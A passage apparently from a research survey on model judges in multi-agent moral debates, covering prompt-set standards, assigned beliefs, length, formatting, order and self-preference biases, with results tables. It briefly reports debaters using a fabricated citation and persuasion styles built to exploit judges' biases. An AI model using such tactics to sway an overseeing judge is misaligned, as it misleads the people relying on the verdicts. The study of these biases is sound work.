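The topic also favoured the side defending free will. Kant's ethics treats free choice as the basis of moral agency, so a judge that applies it will tend to mark down any argument against free will. In one ruling, the judge scored the Empiricist 0.1 and the Supernaturalist 0.9 on the grounds that denying free will was "ethically harmful", without weighing the neuroscience. Giovannelli and Kent recognize this advantage and regard it as the result of applying the standard correctly. The choice of standard might matter less on a question with less connection to Kantian principles, but it might decide far more exchanges in a medical dilemma, where most of them concern duties or harms.

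The logical standard also had views built into it. It included Bayesian reasoning, so the judge could object that a claim was improbable from the start. In one ruling, the judge held that a non-physical mind has a very low prior probability and that philosophical arguments could not make up for this. In terms of the odds model, the judge had chosen the starting odds itself, under a standard the user might take to be neutral. But the judge also accepted an objection to the Empiricist's claim that statements about the physical world are meaningful only if observation can test them. The Supernaturalist had objected that this claim fails its own test.

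A standard in the prompt still leaves the judge room for interpretation. In two runs under the ethical standard, the Empiricist challenged the assumption that moral responsibility implies free will, and the Supernaturalist gave almost the same defence. The judge reached opposite verdicts, depending on which Kantian principle it emphasized. The verdicts may have differed by chance or because of small differences in wording. The base model's training can also affect how it interprets a standard. Giovannelli and Kent warn that setting the weight of ethics to zero does not remove the values a model has acquired. They used only one base model, so their results can't show whether another model would apply the same standard differently.

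The judge's standard also changed the debates themselves, since CHAL's debaters revise their positions after each set of rulings. Under the logic standard, the Supernaturalist usually lost its claims about the soul early and then turned to neuroscience. It started with two pieces of evidence and finished with almost nine on average. By the last round, the rulings had pushed it largely away from its original view, so giving that transcript to a second judge would not remove the first judge's influence.

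### Judges that start with a mistaken belief

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues gave model judges true or false beliefs about technical topics. It used factual claims, so the researchers could tell which judges had started out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims, and each claim fits a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Human judges also took part and reported which broad belief they already held. Every judge chose between two specific claims, read a debate and chose again.

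Among the 92 people who judged a debate in this way, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They changed from a wrong answer to a right one almost five times as often as the reverse. The gap in final accuracy between those who began with a true belief and those who began with a false one measures how much their starting beliefs still mattered. It would be zero if beliefs made no difference and 100 percentage points if they decided every verdict.

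| Judge | Correct with a true belief, before and after the debate | Correct with a false belief, before and after the debate | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7%, 70.2% | 20.0%, 44.4% | 42, 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, 93.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% | 78, 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, 99.5% | 16.7%, 5.6% | 70, 94 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9%, 94.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% | 72, 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, 100% | 6.1%, 7.6% | 93, 92 |
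| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.5%, 20.2% | 93, 80 |

For people, the gap narrowed by 16 points but did not close. Their overall improvement is statistically significant, although the changes within the two smaller groups are not. Among the models, the debates narrowed the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro, left it almost unchanged for Gemini 3 Flash and widened it by 24 points for GPT-5.2.

Claude Sonnet 4's loss of accuracy with a false belief could be due to chance. But its accuracy also fell with a false belief when the second question was about a related claim that the debate had not covered, from 14.6% to 5.6%. With a true belief, its accuracy on that question rose from 88.9% to 96.5%. Both changes were statistically significant before any correction for the number of tests.

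The models' instructions account for some of these gaps. The prompt told each judge that it held the assigned belief and should "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". After the debate, a second prompt showed the judge its earlier answer and told it to take that belief into account and not to rely on general knowledge. The judge could change its mind if the debate gave "sufficiently strong reasons", but the prompt did not specify how strong they had to be. A model that kept a false belief may therefore have been following its instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found the instructions contradictory, which could explain some of the mixed results.

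All five models had the same instructions, so the instructions can't easily explain why the models differed so much. GPT-5.2 gave up most of its few correct answers after reading the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained many. The models may have interpreted the instructions differently, or some may have let the arguments override the instructions more readily. A designer who tests one judge can't assume that another will respond to the same prompt the same way.

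The people read no such instructions and held their own beliefs, so comparing them directly with the models is not fair. Their beliefs were also less closely tied to the specific claims, so they had less bias to overcome. Across the experiments with people, the broad belief matched the first answer in 67% of cases, compared with 87% for models with a belief in the prompt.

Carro and colleagues also ran the debates with judge models that had no assigned belief. Using what they had learned in training, these judges were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate. Their verdicts afterward matched their first answers in 88% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while 75% of the human judges kept theirs. A judge that is usually right before the debate will usually be right to keep its first answer.

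### Can a model have a leaning that its prompt doesn't mention?

A belief acquired in training might affect a judge differently from one in its instructions. Carro and colleagues tried to give three small open models a belief without stating it. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played characters likely to be mistaken about science, such as a person with a lifelong fear of flying. They then kept its activity close to that pattern while it judged debates.

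On its own, the method barely worked for two of the models. Only 34% of Llama 3.1 8B's first answers matched the false belief, compared with 75% when the belief was in the prompt. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 37% and 55%. Because these two models still gave mostly correct answers before the debates, the experiment provides little evidence about how a debate affects a firmly held but unstated belief.

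These small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 42% of the time when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. A weak judge's verdict may therefore seem to reflect its own views when it actually comes from the order of the arguments.

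### When the two groups of judges barely disagree

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is a better test of whether arguments can overcome a starting belief than Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims. The COVID-19 study tested starting beliefs only weakly because its two groups began just 2.2 points apart. The people in the 2026 study started 42 points apart, because Carro and colleagues wrote the claims so that a mistaken general belief would lead to a mistaken specific answer.

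Rahman and colleagues also used model judges with personas that mirrored the people's beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that those judges were more accurate than both people and models without a persona. In Carro and colleagues' own study, models with an assigned belief were about as accurate as people. They suggest that the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides what the model already knows. A persona with a point of view doesn't necessarily make a model a worse judge, at least on questions where the model can use what it already knows.

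### Hearing one side or both

Claude Sonnet 4 judges relied more on their own views after hearing a debate, but less after hearing a single consultant argue for a claim. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among judges with a false one, shrinking the gap between them from 81 percentage points to 54. After a debate, the gap grew from 78 points to 85.

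The consultancies did not make the judge more accurate overall. Half of the consultants defended a true claim and half a false one, and the judge became more likely to believe whichever claim it heard defended. In a debate, the judge also read a case for its existing view, along with replies to the arguments against that view, so it could keep its position and give better reasons for it.

The 2025 study found a similar pattern with subjective questions and a different judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge gave its usual verdict on a question 77.7% of the time after consultancies and about 85% of the time after debates, where a second debater answered the first. Each side of a question had a consultant in half of the eight sessions, so a judge that always believed the consultant would have split its verdicts evenly.

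Verdicts may also be more consistent because opponents expose bad arguments, at least on questions where one side has the better case. And in the 2026 study, the gap was smaller after debates than before for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, a designer can't count on balanced debaters to neutralize the judge's own views. In the confidentiality debate, a judge that leans toward disclosure can take its reasons from the consequentialist, and one that leans toward silence can take them from the duty-based ethicist. Adding a third persona would leave the judge with the position it already prefers.

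### Measuring a judge's moral leaning

Testing how a judge's own views affect verdicts in moral debates would require combining parts of two studies by Carro and colleagues. The 2025 study used moral questions but did not measure the judge's leaning, and Carro and colleagues proposed measuring judges' beliefs as a next step. In the 2026 study, they recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate, but used factual claims. They chose questions with known answers because a change of mind on a subjective question would not show that the judgment had improved, and they left subjective questions for a separate paper.

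The 2025 study measured the debaters' moral leanings with a method that could also be used on judges. It asked each model the same questions repeatedly and calculated the entropy of its answers, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and 1.10 when it splits its responses evenly among the two answers and a refusal. The four debaters' averages were between 0.011 and 0.021, so they almost always repeated their answers. If judge models are equally consistent, a few questions before each debate would be enough to record their leanings.

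Judges are likely to differ in those leanings, as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the online dilemmas described earlier. The previous section compared two opposed judges by the probabilities they reported, but two opposed groups of judges can be compared by their verdicts alone.

On factual claims, the gap in accuracy between two groups of judges is the gap in how often they choose a particular claim. A similar gap can be measured in the confidentiality case by counting how often each group chooses disclosure. Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of the other choose it before reading any debate, a gap of 70 points. If the gap is still about 70 points after the debate, verdicts still depend on who judges, even if both groups have moved somewhat toward the same side. A much smaller gap would mean that the transcript had led judges with different values to similar conclusions.

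### From factual claims to moral questions

The size of the gaps in the 2026 study probably won't carry over to moral debates. A model instructed to hold a false belief about supersonic aircraft has also learned about Concorde in training. If a debater mentions Concorde, that training may outweigh the instruction. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement may therefore have come from recalling facts rather than from weighing the arguments. Moral questions have no comparable fact that settles them. If a judge leans toward disclosure because of its training, the debate has to overcome that training rather than draw on it.

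This suggests that a moral leaning could be harder to shift than an assigned factual belief. But models may hold some moral views less firmly than facts, and a good argument on a close dilemma might easily change them. The prompt's large effect in both CHAL and the 2026 study also suggests that instructions can move a judge far from the answer it would otherwise give. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of leaning on the same moral questions.

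The results for people are the least safe to apply elsewhere. People with mistaken beliefs improved on unfamiliar technical topics, where many had little reason to defend their first answer. Someone who believes that doctors must always keep a patient's secrets may be more attached to that view than to a guess about aviation policy. The models in the same study did not reliably improve even on the technical topics, so a system that replaces human judges with models can't rely on the human result.

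The tendency to return to the same side has better support because it appeared with both factual and subjective questions and with more than one judge. It was not universal, and easy questions explain some of it.

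## Do judges reward length and style over argument?

A judge with no moral leaning can still favour one debater because of how that debater writes. Length is the feature researchers have studied most. A judge shows verbosity bias if it prefers longer text even when the extra words add nothing of value.

This bias is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. In the confidentiality debate, a 300-word speech might answer an objection that a 100-word speech ignores, and a judge that prefers the longer speech may be right.

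### Early evidence from chatbots and debates

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had a small model write 100 answers to each of three tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs. It tended to choose the longer one, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, though, so the researchers also tested GPT-4 on pairs of conversations that people had already compared. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one.

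The measure of this difference is zero for a judge that agrees with people equally often in both situations. It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. People also tended to prefer longer text in this collection, so GPT-4 differed from them only in the strength of that preference.

Khan and colleagues also had trouble separating length from quality in debates. Debaters won more often when they revised their arguments in response to criticism, but the revised arguments were also longer, so the researchers could not tell whether the revision or the added length had helped. They then held a tournament, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Debaters with higher word targets earned higher ratings. The researchers concluded that their model judges favoured longer arguments, even ones of lower quality, and they set strict word limits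 in their main experiments.

### Padding one answer and cutting another

Two tests used together can separate a judge's preference for length from its preference for completeness. In the first, the judge compares an answer with a longer version that adds no new facts. A judge that scores only content should call this a tie. In the second, the judge compares a complete answer with a copy that stops partway through, and should choose the complete one.

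Soumik (2026) gave both tests to five models in *Judging the Judges*. The padding test used 50 pairs of answers, in which the originals averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. The cutting test used 25 pairs, in which the complete answers averaged 485 words and the shortened ones 182.

The padding score is the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter text. It runs from −1, when the judge always prefers the shorter text, to +1, when it always prefers the longer. A score of +0.40 could mean the judge chose the longer text 70% of the time and the shorter 30%, or 50% and 10% with ties in the other 40%.

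| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, detailed prompt | Preferred the complete answer, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With a simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer text in the padding test. GPT-4o and Claude did not, but they nearly always chose the complete answer in the cutting test. These two seem to have rewarded length only when it added content. A judge that always chose the longer text would also have passed the cutting test, so that test is informative only alongside the padding test.

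The evidence that Claude prefers shorter text is weak. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means that it chose the shorter text six more times than the longer, which could easily be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro correspond to differences of 22 and 20 pairs, which are much less likely to be due to chance.

The content of the padding may also have affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it, and some readers might find the added explanation useful. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that padding can change an answer's fluency and style as well as its length. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these 16 pairs by their actual length, but the pairs do not test whether a judge rewards padding.

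The detailed prompt asked judges to reason step by step and to score each answer on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judges also read each pair in both orders. Together, these changes raised the padding score for four of the five judges, but they also raised Claude's agreement with people's preferences on a general chatbot benchmark from 58% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore improve a judge overall while making it more sensitive to length.

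The criteria may explain part of the increase, because a longer answer can look more complete and more deeply reasoned. But they can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o's score still rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning without the criteria.

Soumik ran these tests in 2025, and newer models may behave differently, but a preference for longer text also appears in more recent work. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four other judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compare summaries of news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of those extra words probably carried useful information, so the 74% figure doesn't measure bias alone.

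### Formatting, citations and hedged wording

Formatting influenced Soumik's judges more than length did. When they compared the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold text, all five preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same scale as before. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, and they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

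The preference was strong for mathematics and factual questions but much weaker for creative writing, where Claude's score was zero. Moral arguments in continuous prose may be more like creative writing in this respect, though Soumik did not test them. A designer can easily avoid the problem by removing all formatting before the judge reads the transcript.

According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, judge models also favour text with citations, numbers and technical terms, and may not check whether these are correct. The made-up citation in the free-will debate described earlier may have helped the Empiricist in this way.

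Expressions of uncertainty have the opposite effect. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers with added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which did not change whether the answers were correct. Most of the judges marked these answers down, but people did not. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without such phrases and 47.8% with them. The acceptance rate of the larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, so stronger judges may be less affected.

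### People respond to style too

Replacing model judges with people would not remove these effects. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken conversation systems, human judges also preferred longer responses. Their length bias was 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for model judges on the same task.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between models about a detective story and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a common weakness in human judgment. Across four such styles, including greater length, verdicts shifted toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

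The effect of length alone was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so the extra length wasn't pure padding. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which changing the style swayed at least one model judge, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary debates.

### How a preference for length can favour a moral view

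In the confidentiality debate, the duty-based ethicist can state a position in one sentence, while the care ethicist's position includes several conditions, among them a deadline. If these conditions make the care ethicist's speeches longer, a judge that favours length will also tend to favour care ethics, even if it otherwise favours neither side. This is an inference, since the experiments on length did not compare rival moral views.

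The odds model gives a rough idea of how large the effect of length could be. If a judge has no leaning toward either side, the arguments are equally strong, and the judge must name a winner, a padding score of +0.40 would give the longer side 70% of the verdicts, or odds of 7 to 3. An argument would have the same effect on an ideal judge if it were about 2.3 times as likely to be made when that side is right as when it is wrong. The expanded answers in Soumik's test were on average almost three times as long as the originals, so smaller differences in length would probably matter less.

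Some of the tests described earlier would not detect the effect of speech length. Rerunning the debate would not reveal it, because the same personas tend to write speeches of similar length each time. Swapping base models between the two sides would not remove it either if one position leads to longer speeches whichever model argues it. A judge that answers without a transcript has no speeches to compare, so if its answer changes after it reads the debate, a researcher could mistake the effect of length for the effect of the arguments.

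A position with many conditions may also lose support because it sounds hesitant. "Warn her if he refuses by Friday" states a condition, while "I'm not sure we should warn her" expresses doubt. If a judge treats both as hedging, the care ethicist could lose some or all of the advantage it gained by writing more.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas in classic novels from five ethical perspectives, including duty-based, utilitarian and care ethics. For each dilemma and perspective, the model wrote eight arguments and judged them against one another in pairs. Arguments that won more often earned a higher reward. Before any correction for length, an argument one standard deviation longer than the others earned about 0.30 standard deviations more reward.

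Of the stylistic features measured, the reward most favoured words such as "must" and "should". During training, the model used these words more and used "though" and "even if" less, so it made fewer concessions to the other side. It also used "may" and "might" more often, so it didn't simply become dogmatic. A judge with these preferences would credit the care ethicist for length but might penalize its concessions. The study can't show which effect would be larger, because the model compared only arguments made from the same perspective.

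A researcher could measure the effect of length directly by writing a short and a long version of each speech with the same claims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the care ethicist wins 70 of 100 debates when its speeches are long and its opponent's are short, and 50 when the lengths are reversed. If the effects of length and content add, the average of 60 wins is 10 above an even split because of the position and its arguments, and length moves the result by another 10 in either direction. It is hard to write a short version that keeps every condition in the long one.

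### Word limits and length-matched rewriting

Khan and colleagues asked debaters for about 100 words per argument and discarded arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They generated three candidates for each argument they needed, and if too few were the right length, they shortened an overlong one and marked the cut. Asking for a length would not have been enough, because Claude 2.1 sometimes exceeded the requested length by 70 words.

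Very tight word limits can make judges less accurate. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tested limits from 30 to 300 words in debates between a true and a false answer. For most models, confident verdicts for the false answer were least common at around 90 to 120 words. Shorter answers may have left out details that the judge needed.

The best word limit for a factual question may be too short for a moral position with several conditions. In 100 words, the duty-based ethicist can state its rule and answer two objections, while the care ethicist may need all 100 to describe its proposal. A designer could let each debater state its full position before the debate and limit only the arguments that follow. The judge would still see one longer statement, but the care ethicist could explain its conditions and still have room to reply.

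Another option is to have a model rewrite the texts to the same length. Zarei and colleagues found that between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within 10% of the target length, depending on the model. They used a program to count the words and prompt the model for revisions until the summary fit, which worked for 796 of 800 summaries. The longer summary then won about 57% of decided comparisons instead of 74%. The number of revisions was almost unrelated to the judges' preferences, so the rewriting probably did little damage to the summaries.

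When judges had to choose a winner between the length-matched summaries, reversing the order still changed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on order when they can't easily tell which of two texts is better. Letting judges declare a tie and asking them to consider each criterion separately reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

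Rewriting could do more harm in a moral debate than in a news summary. If a model shortens the care ethicist's speech by removing the deadline, a proposal to eventually warn the partner becomes a proposal to keep urging the patient to speak. The rewriting model then affects the outcome before the judge reads anything. Lengthening the duty-based ethicist's speech instead avoids this loss but adds padding that some judges may reward.

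### Adjusting the results for length

Researchers can also compare only answers that already have similar lengths, without editing them. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) separate the reasons an answer wins into the amount of information it contains, which grows with length, and qualities such as correctness and consistency, which do not depend on length. They match answers by length so that comparisons reflect the latter qualities more.

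Comparing only answers of similar length can change the result considerably. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which evaluates medical models, one model beat the version it was built from on 75.3% of all questions but on only 59.5% of those where both answers were similar in length. For four of the models, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length, too few for a reliable comparison. If one persona in a debate almost always writes more, there might be no speeches of similar length to compare.

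Statistical adjustment can correct for length while using every comparison. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates how often a model's answers would win if they were as long as its opponent's. This reduces how much a model can gain from being prompted to write more. Arena-Hard-v2, a newer benchmark, also corrects for length when it combines the verdicts, according to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026). The answers and individual verdicts stay the same, so debaters' speeches would not need to be shortened.

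The adjustment needs many comparisons, so it can't correct the verdict on a single dilemma. It also needs cases where length and position vary separately. If the care ethicist always writes more, it's impossible to tell from the data whether the judge favours its position or the length of its answers, and the adjustment might remove credit the care ethicist earned by giving good reasons for its conditions. A correction based on other tasks may not fit, since Saito and colleagues found that the relationship between length and preference differed even among their three writing tasks.

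A length penalty based on comparisons within a group also misses growth that the whole group shares. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues penalized arguments that were longer than others about the same dilemma. This nearly eliminated the reward for length, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words during training.

### Scoring by separate criteria

Scoring arguments on separate criteria also lets a position keep all its conditions, but the results so far are mixed. Soumik's detailed prompt used separate criteria and usually increased the preference for length, while Zarei and colleagues tested their criteria only for effects of order. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models with plain instructions ranked longer arguments less accurately than short ones, and examples or step-by-step reasoning reduced the problem. That study measured accuracy rather than preference for length,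 so it does not contradict Soumik's finding that reasoning can increase that preference.

The судging criteria probably affect how much a judge rewards length. Scoring for "completeness" encourages a judge to reward a longer speech, while asking "Does the speech answer the strongest objection?" can favour a short one. With that question, a judge could credit the care ethicist for explaining what happens to the partner before the deadline, but not for repeating that relationships matter. No one has tested whether such questions reduce verbosity bias in moral debates. A designer can check by adding filler to one side's speeches and seeing whether its scores rise.

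## Do judges favour text from their own model, and does hiding authorship help?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate text from its own base model above equally good text from other models. In the confidentiality debate, it would help any debater that runs on the same base model as the judge, even if all the speeches were the same length.

A judge may pick its own model's text because it recognizes the text as its own, or because the wording is familiar, even if it doesn't detect who wrote it. The text may also be better than the alternative, in which case the judge has made no mistake. Hiding the author's name could help against recognition, but the style remains familiar unless someone rewrites the speech.

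### Recognition and familiarity

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* raised the problem of judges favouring their own model in debates in 2023. GPT-4 judged 200 debates in which GPT-4 argued the negative side and GPT-3.5-Turbo the affirmative, and 200 more with the sides swapped. It chose the GPT-4 debater 136 times to 52 when that debater was negative and 120 to 77 when it was affirmative, and the rest were ties. The paper concluded that a model might not judge fairly when the debaters run on different models. But GPT-4 was also the stronger model and may have argued better, and no other judge read the same debates.

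In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) looked for a link between a model's preference for its own text and self-recognition, its ability to tell that text from text by people or other models. They don't assume that a model has any concept of itself. Three models summarized news articles and then compared summaries in pairs. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

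The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred those summaries. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. In another test, they labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to whichever summary carried their own label, but on the other the swap made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A distinctive style could make a summary both easier to recognize and more appealing to the judge.

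Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, explain the bias by familiarity, which they measure with perplexity. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. If the model gave every word in a speech a probability of one in two, the perplexity would be 2, and at one in ten it would be 10. Models usually assign lower perplexity to their own text than to other text.

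The study used chatbot conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. Three judges had negative differences, meaning that they underrated their own answers. GPT-4's 42.5% comes from only 278 pairs and is not far below the 50% expected by chance, so some of the difference may come from pairs that were hard to judge.

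Most of the open models favoured text with low perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people did. The preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the two answers. This suggests a judge can favour familiar text without recognizing its author. But Wataoka and colleagues could not measure perplexity for GPT-4, so they could not test this explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

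### How much of the preference is justified?

When a task has correct answers, researchers can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The models that solved more problems preferred their own answers more often, and these preferences were mostly correct. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own, it was right 96.6% of the time.

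When its own answer was the wrong one, the same judge still chose it 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model is seldom wrong. If a judge's own answer was the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, it could choose that answer every time and still be right 96% of the time.

Chen and colleagues treated a judge's preference for its own wrong answer over a right one as harmful self-preference. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also have trouble recognizing the solution, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge supports both wrong answers equally, its preference doesn't depend on who wrote them.

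They repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, using 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. The remainder varied widely between judges and tasks. The figures in the table are average probabilities, and a "worse" answer is one that ranked below the alternative according to an answer key or other models.

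| Judge | Task | Support for its own worse answer | Points above its support for other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 42.4% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 21.4% | −3.8 |
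| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The last row matters for the link between self-preference and recognition because it comes from a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' news summary experiment. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries less support than those of other models, which is the opposite of self-preference. This collection had only 59 such summaries, but GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, and both models showed it on the other collection.

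The correction removed about 99% of the measured self-preference in mathematics, but only 79% in instruction following and 68% in questions about common misconceptions, which are both open-ended tasks. Moral debates are also open-ended, so the mathematics figure is probably too optimistic for them. But a clear effect also remained on general knowledge questions for several large models, so having a correct answer does not guarantee a small bias.

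These studies disagree about whether having the judge reason before it decides reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results after correcting for difficulty, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found self-preference in two models built for reasoning, measured against the judgments of other models.

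### One answer, several judges

Another way to control for quality is to give the same answer to several judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. If the other seven judges placed an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it placed it second, the bias for that answer was two places.

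All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Qwen3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, though still slightly higher than the other judges did.

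This method does not show why a judge ranks its own answer highly. The same model writes the answer and judges it, so a model that favours a certain treatment may recommend it and will then rank that answer highly. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is also unclear whether a model or its critics ranked them more accurately.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers controlled for quality and for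 how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

The selections were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A familiar choice of content was therefore not enough to produce self-preference on this task. The contrast with the medical answers suggests that writing style may cause much of the effect, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

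### The confidentiality debate with mixed models and with one model

Suppose GPT plays the consequentialist, Claude the duty-based ethicist and Gemini the care ethicist, and another copy of Claude judges. If the judge favours Claude's writing, it will favour the duty-based ethicist's case for silence, regardless of its own position on confidentiality. As with speech length, rerunning the debate with the same models in the same roles would not reveal this advantage.

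The designer can rotate the base models so that each persona runs on Claude in one of three debates. No persona then has the advantage more often than the others, although the advantage can still decide any single debate. Alternatively, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* recommends a judge model that none of the debaters uses. A model from a different developer is safer, because judges in the medical study ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, though this figure includes each judge's bias toward its own answers.

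A researcher can estimate the advantage by giving the same transcripts to several judges. In an invented example, models A and B debate many dilemmas and swap sides. A wins 65% of the debates when A judges and 50% when B judges. The 15-point difference combines A's preference for A with B's preference for B. If A wins 55% when a model from a third developer judges, then A's self-preference adds about 10 points to A's win rate, and B's adds about 5 to B's. This assumes that the third judge doesn't prefer either model's style.

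The paper also recommends using one model in every role. The judge then can't favour a debater because of its base model, since the same model writes every speech. But it may still favour the persona whose prose is closest to the model's default style. The care ethicist's advice to talk to the patient, offer support and agree on a deadline may sound much like an ordinary chatbot reply, while a duty-based ethicist who writes in short, absolute rules would sound less familiar.

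This second effect is an inference, because none of these experiments compared personas that share a base model. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges favour low-perplexity text even when another model wrote it, which supports the inference. Chae and colleagues found no advantage for familiar selections, which counts somewhat against it, but those selections contained no prose that the models had written themselves.

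A researcher using an open model could test the idea by first measuring the perplexity of each speech without the persona's prompt. They could then write each argument in both the model's usual style and a very different one, keeping the claims the same. If the usual style wins more often for every persona, familiarity affects the verdict.

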